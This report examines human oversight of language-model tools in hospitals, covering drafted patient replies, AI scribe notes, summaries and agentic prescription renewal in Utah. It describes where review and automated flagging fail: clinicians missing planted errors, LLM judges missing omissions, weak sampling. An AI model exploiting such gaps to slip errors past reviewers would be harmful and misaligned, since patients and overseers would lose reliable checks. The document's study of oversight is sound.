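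Language models may be more useful for finding errors that fixed rules miss. Ong, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety*, tested one across 16 specialties. *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review*, a 2026 study from China, reports that screening by the model combined with a physician's review detected significantly more medication errors than either did alone. The study tests models that run on a hospital's own computers. Such models have an advantage for audits because they change only when the hospital changes them.

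A hospital can avoid many of these problems by using a language model to improve the rules behind its alerts rather than to write each alert. At Vanderbilt, researchers asked ChatGPT for suggestions on improving existing alerts. Staff can reject a bad suggestion before any clinician sees it, and the revised alert still follows a fixed rule, so an auditor can read the rule, test it and count the alerts it produces.

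## What happens to oversight when the tool drafts or acts?

Alerts need a clinician's attention now and then, but a clinician needs to check every visit note, patient reply or prescription that software drafts, because anything the clinician approves unread goes ahead as the software wrote it.

When a tool drafts text instead of issuing alerts, a hospital should worry about too few corrections rather than too many overrides, because a doctor who signs every draft without reading it produces a log with no sign of trouble.

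A low correction rate is as ambiguous as a high override rate. Suppose a doctor signs 100 drafted notes and changes five. The doctor may have fixed the only five that contained errors, but if 20 contained errors, the doctor missed at least 15. Counting edits can't distinguish these cases, since many edits concern style. Someone has to know which drafts were wrong, either by reading a sample independently or by planting errors on purpose.

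### Drafted replies to patients

In a simulation published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025, Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care doctors 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply, and looked at what the doctors changed before sending. Four drafts contained errors the researchers knew about. On average the doctors missed two-thirds of these drafts, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. At least 13 doctors missed each one, and only one doctor fixed all four. Yet 90% of the doctors called the drafts trustworthy, and 75% thought they were safe to use.

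Twenty doctors is a small sample, and a doctor who knows the patient might spot a wrong medicine at once. But more than a fifth of these drafts were wrong, and where errors are rarer, doctors have less reason to look for them and may catch a smaller share.

*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in live pilots seldom used AI-drafted replies to patients and nearly always had to edit them. At a Dutch hospital, 100 clinicians sent 919 replies over 16 weeks and started from the draft in 58% of them. Only 43% of those replies kept more than a tenth of the suggested text, according to *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*. In one example, the draft gave a patient with norovirus a three-week wait before sending a stool sample. The clinician advised four weeks and explained what would happen if the result was high.

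Clinicians who edit drafts heavily are hardly accepting them blindly, but the amount of editing doesn't show how many errors they missed. Editing also takes time. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes research on 146,000 conversations between patients and doctors at a rural health system. A doctor who has to fix a bad draft may well take longer than one who writes from scratch.

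### Visit notes and summaries

An AI scribe listens to a consultation and drafts the note. In a two-month pilot in 2024, 31 physicians used one for 7,545 notes, and physicians rated 356 of these for errors (*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*). The raters found omissions in 18% and made-up content in 11.5%, according to *Beyond accuracy and time saved*. Errors in 5.3% could have caused serious harm if nobody had corrected them. Physicians edited a median of 9% of the text. They could report only the errors they noticed, so the true rates may be higher.

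The count also depends heavily on how strict the standard is. *One note in three* (2026) ran three commercial scribes on the same 142 consultations and had two language models try to refute each suspected error. The share of sampled notes with a verified failure ranged from 28% to 97% across standards. Changing only the reviewing models' instruction moved the share of suspected errors they verified from 9% to 79%.

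Such counts don't show whether physicians catch the errors. *From authoring to editing* points out that studies of scribes in use have mostly measured time and workload. These studies don't show whether clinicians review drafts well, or at all.

The most encouraging result comes from *For the record*, in which human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Some transcription errors are easy to see, as when one cardiology clinic's Dutch-language scribe turned the heart drug nebivolol into a remark that the patient was having no fun (*Transforming Cardiology with AI*). The clinic also caught the line "Advice: continue chemotherapy" in a draft, after a patient had talked about their cancer treatment. That error is harder to spot because a doctor might have written it. Omissions are even harder to spot because every sentence in the note can be correct.

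Careful review can use up the time a draft was meant to save. *For the record* cites a simulation in which clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each drafted note, or an hour and a half for 20 patients. At Kyoto University Hospital, researchers randomly assigned eye doctors to edit AI drafts or write from scratch, and 17 finished the trial. Editing saved about a minute per discharge summary, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and editing referral letters took longer than writing them from scratch (*Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation*).

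To check a summary of a long record properly, a doctor has to read the record that the summary was meant to save them from reading. In a small test of rehabilitation discharge summaries, AI cut the median writing time from 23 minutes to 10, but 9 of the 11 summaries that staff checked for safety had at least one error.

Errors can also pass from one document to the next. *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (2026) tested this by adding an unsupported diagnosis to a patient's record, having a language model summarise the record, and checking whether the summary dropped the diagnosis, mentioned it as a possibility or stated it as fact. One clinician reviewed the summaries and had time for only 24 pairs, because each pair had to be judged against the full record. A ward doctor has much less time. If the unsupported diagnosis is already in the notes, a doctor who compares the summary with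 them will find that the two agree.

### Tools that act

Few hospitals let software act in clinical care yet. *AI Ethics 2.0*, an editorial by Liao and Blumenthal-Barby, cites a survey in which 43% of health systems were piloting agentic tools and 3% used them in live clinical work. It also describes several such tools. Others are in Utah, where the state can temporarily relax a rule for one company. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* and a Utah Department of Commerce briefing explain how physicians supervise the Utah tools.

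| Tool | What it does | How people supervise it |
|---|---|---|
| TrustedMDT, Oxford University Hospitals | Summarises records, stages cancers, drafts treatment plans | The cancer team reviews the plans |
| Hippocratic AI, more than 50 health systems | Phones patients to arrange tests and follow up | The agents make the calls autonomously |
| Doctronic, Utah | Renews common prescriptions | A physician approves every renewal in the first stage |
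| Legion Health, Utah | Renews psychiatric prescriptions | A physician reviews the first 250 requests before the pharmacy gets them and the next 1,000 afterwards, then monthly samples |
| Nolla Health, Utah | Diagnoses mild acne and prescribes creams and gels | Two physicians approve every prescription in the first stage |

Nolla's tool starts new treatments, which probably justifies the second physician. Checking every Hippocratic AI call is not feasible. The company's agents have logged over 115 million interactions with patients. If each took three minutes to replay, reviewing them all would take about 3,200 people a year of full-time work.

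### Utah's prescription renewals

Doctronic's chatbot is the best documented of these tools. A patient proves their identity and photographs the label of a medicine they already take. The software checks the prescription against a national database, and the patient answers questions about side effects, other drugs and recent tests. The software then either recommends a renewal or passes the case to a physician. It can't change a dose, start a new drug or renew a controlled substance.

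The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out how much physicians must review.

| Stage | What physicians review |
|---|---|
| First 250 patients | Every decision, before the prescription goes to the pharmacy |
| Next 1,000 patients | Every decision, after the prescription has gone |
| After that | 5% to 10% of renewals each month |

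*Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) reports that the list covered 192 drugs, so the 250 reviews in the original first stage would have averaged little more than one per drug. The state has since changed the rule so that each group of medicines needs 250 prescriptions of its own, and the office's approval, before it can move to the second stage. This is an improvement, but 250 reviews without a serious error would still be consistent with a true serious-error rate of up to 1.2%.

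The pilot was still in its first stage after seven months, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, though people often call it autonomous. The article describes the second-stage review as a 10% sample, which conflicts with the agreement. The pilot's first term ended in October 2026, and the state had to decide separately on any extension.

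During the first five months, physicians checked every request. Of every 1,000 requests, the software recommended renewing about 720. The reviewing physician wanted more information in about 65 of those. A second physician reviewed these and was satisfied with most of them, leaving about 22 that neither had approved. The software passed the other 280 requests to a physician, who thought it had been too cautious in about 87.

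Without physician review, all 65 of those doubtful renewals would have gone straight to a pharmacy. Probably few were dangerous. An early update, the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, reports no serious safety incidents and rates the disagreements as minor-to-moderate risk at most. But the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, and they judged each renewal on the information the software had gathered. If it failed to ask about a symptom, the physicians might not have known about it. The state has begun an independent review.

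Doctronic's figure, that one physician or the other approved 97% of the recommended renewals, also slightly overstates the tool's performance. The second physician reviewed only cases that the first had not approved, so the second review could only raise the figure. Legion has to reach more than 98% agreement before its tool can move on, which may be more than physicians can reach with each other. According to State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, reviewers agree with Doctronic's software about as often as they agree with each other. If that rate is around 91%, a human doctor would also fail Legion's test, unless psychiatric renewals are much more clear-cut.

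Monthly sampling, the last stage, differs from approval in that it can measure an error rate over several months but stops very few errors. Suppose the software issues 1,000 renewals in a month and 20 are wrong. A random 5% sample has about a 36% chance of containing none of the 20. Even when it contains one, the other 19 patients keep their wrong prescriptions.

### Checking only the doubtful cases

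A hospital can instead have people check only the outputs that are least certain or could do the most harm. This is called selective review, and the difficulty is identifying those outputs. *Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents* (Qiu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested one method on a small language model that a hospital can run on its own computers. In simulated consultations based on past cases, the model took a history, ordered tests and proposed a diagnosis.

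Asking a model to rate its own confidence works badly. The model Qiu's team tested gave more than 60% of cases one of its two highest scores, so there was no good cutoff for deciding which cases to accept. The team instead showed the same model only the history, examination and test results, without the diagnosis or the reasoning behind it, and asked whether this evidence was sufficient to support a diagnosis. The software turned the answer into a score from 0 to 1, accepted the higher-scoring half of cases automatically and sent the rest to a clinician.

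The model made 88 wrong diagnoses on 551 cases of seven common acute conditions. Half the cases were sent for review, and these included 85 of the errors, leaving three among the about 275 accepted cases.

As a safeguard for harder cases, the hospital tests the method on 120 to 300 of its own past cases before accepting anything. The lower confidence limit for accuracy among accepted cases must reach 95%. If it doesn't, the model repeats each consultation five times and the software checks the results for agreement. If that also fails, clinicians review everything.

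The safeguard was needed because only 55% of the accepted diagnoses were right on a benchmark covering nine groups of specialties. A stronger model raised this to only 86%, so every case went to clinicians. For liver cancer, accuracy among accepted cases fell from 98.9% to 84.6% when the researchers removed the imaging reports.

These are good results for choosing what to review, but the test did not require clinicians to find the 85 errors, and the doctors in Biro's simulation missed most of the errors in front of them. Clinicians would still have to review half the cases. Some errors also come with plenty of evidence. In one case the model collected the right ultrasound findings, misread an inflamed gallbladder as simple gallstone pain, and still scored 0.85, high enough for automatic acceptance.

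### 400 actions a day

Selective review can be better than checking everything. Suppose, as an invented example, that a tool proposes 400 actions a day, eight of them wrong, and each check takes a minute. A reviewer who checks all 400 catches 60% of the errors. A reviewer who checks only a flagged fifth catches 90% of the errors in that group, because there are fewer actions to check and errors are more common among them. Selective review then catches more errors overall if the flagged group contains at least six of the eight.

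| | Check all 400 | Check 80, good flags | Check 80, poor flags | Check 80 at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 6 h 40 min | 1 h 20 min | 1 h 20 min | 1 h 20 min |
| Share of errors among those checked | 100% | 70% | 40% | 20% |
| Errors caught | 4.8 | 5.0 | 2.9 | 1.4 |
| Errors left | 3.2 | 3.0 | 5.1 | 6.6 |

The hospital saves more than five hours whether the flags are good or poor, but it lets through slightly fewer errors with good flags and about two more a day with poor ones. At these catch rates, the flags have to include at least two-thirds of the errors for selective review to let through fewer. Qiu's method flagged far more than two-thirds of the errors, but it flagged half the cases instead of a fifth.

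The 90% matters just as much. If reviewers catch only 60% of the flagged errors, 4.6 errors remain even with good flags. The hospital could spend some of the saved time on longer checks. Five minutes on each of the 80 flagged actions would take as long as one minute on each of the 400.

Checking everything can also leave more errors than the table shows. If reviewers miss two-thirds of errors, as the doctors in Biro's study did, 5.3 errors remain after nearly seven hours of work, and even the poor flags do slightly better.

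A language model could easily produce poor flags. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) describes models that check AI-written notes but miss omissions. One of the prompts it examines is an instruction to consider each thing in the note that is worded differently from the transcript. If the scribe left out an allergy, the note has no wording to compare. Flags are alerts too, so a hospital that adopts selective review has to audit them like any others.

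That means reading some of the actions the software didn't flag. In the invented example, checking 20 of these a day would take 20 minutes. After 60 working days, a careful reviewer would expect to find about nine errors if the flags were good and 18 if they were poor. Some actions should go to a person regardless of the software's confidence. Doctronic's original list included apixaban, a blood thinner, and a mistake with it could do far more harm than one with an allergy tablet.

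### Should a person approve every action?

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) thinks a physician should authorise every renewal. In April it asked the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot, arguing that patients who keep renewing without an assessment could stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that a physician was reviewing every refill in the first stage. This answered the immediate worry but not the objection to renewals without a physician, because the pilot is designed to remove that review later.

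Another argument for full approval is that nobody knows at the start where a tool goes wrong. A hospital can't tell whether the flagged actions include 70% of the errors or 40% until people have also checked the unflagged ones. Full approval also gives someone a chance to stop a rare but disastrous action before it reaches a patient.

The main argument against having people check every output is that they do it badly. Hospital leaders already doubt that there are enough staff to do it, and a hurried approval may do harm by reassuring everyone else. For example, a pharmacist who believes that a physician has read a renewal may look at it less carefully. Utah also has about 40 new pilot proposals. If each needed 250 reviews before the tool could act, staff would have to do about 10,000 reviews, and many more if each group of medicines needed its own 250.

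Responsibility is a problem whether the software acts alone or a physician approves each prescription. In Utah, every AI renewal carries a licensed physician's name, even when the software approves it under a protocol. Once the software works alone, that physician will be responsible for prescriptions they may never see. If the physician has to approve each one in a few seconds, they are responsible for errors they had little chance of finding.

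On balance, having a clinician approve every action makes sense while a tool is new, and for longer where a mistake would be serious or hard to undo. For routine renewals, this should be temporary, and the hospital should use that time to test the flags. It should also return to full approval when the tool changes. Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of health policy and law, warns that vendors may change a tool after it has been accepted without the scrutiny it first received, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. Doctronic has said it can tune its software to approve more renewals and hopes to add more drugs.

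A hospital can test whether its reviewers catch errors by adding a few deliberately wrong drafts to the queue, with a block that stops those drafts from reaching patients. If reviewers approve seven out of ten of them, requiring a signature on every action mostly wastes their time.
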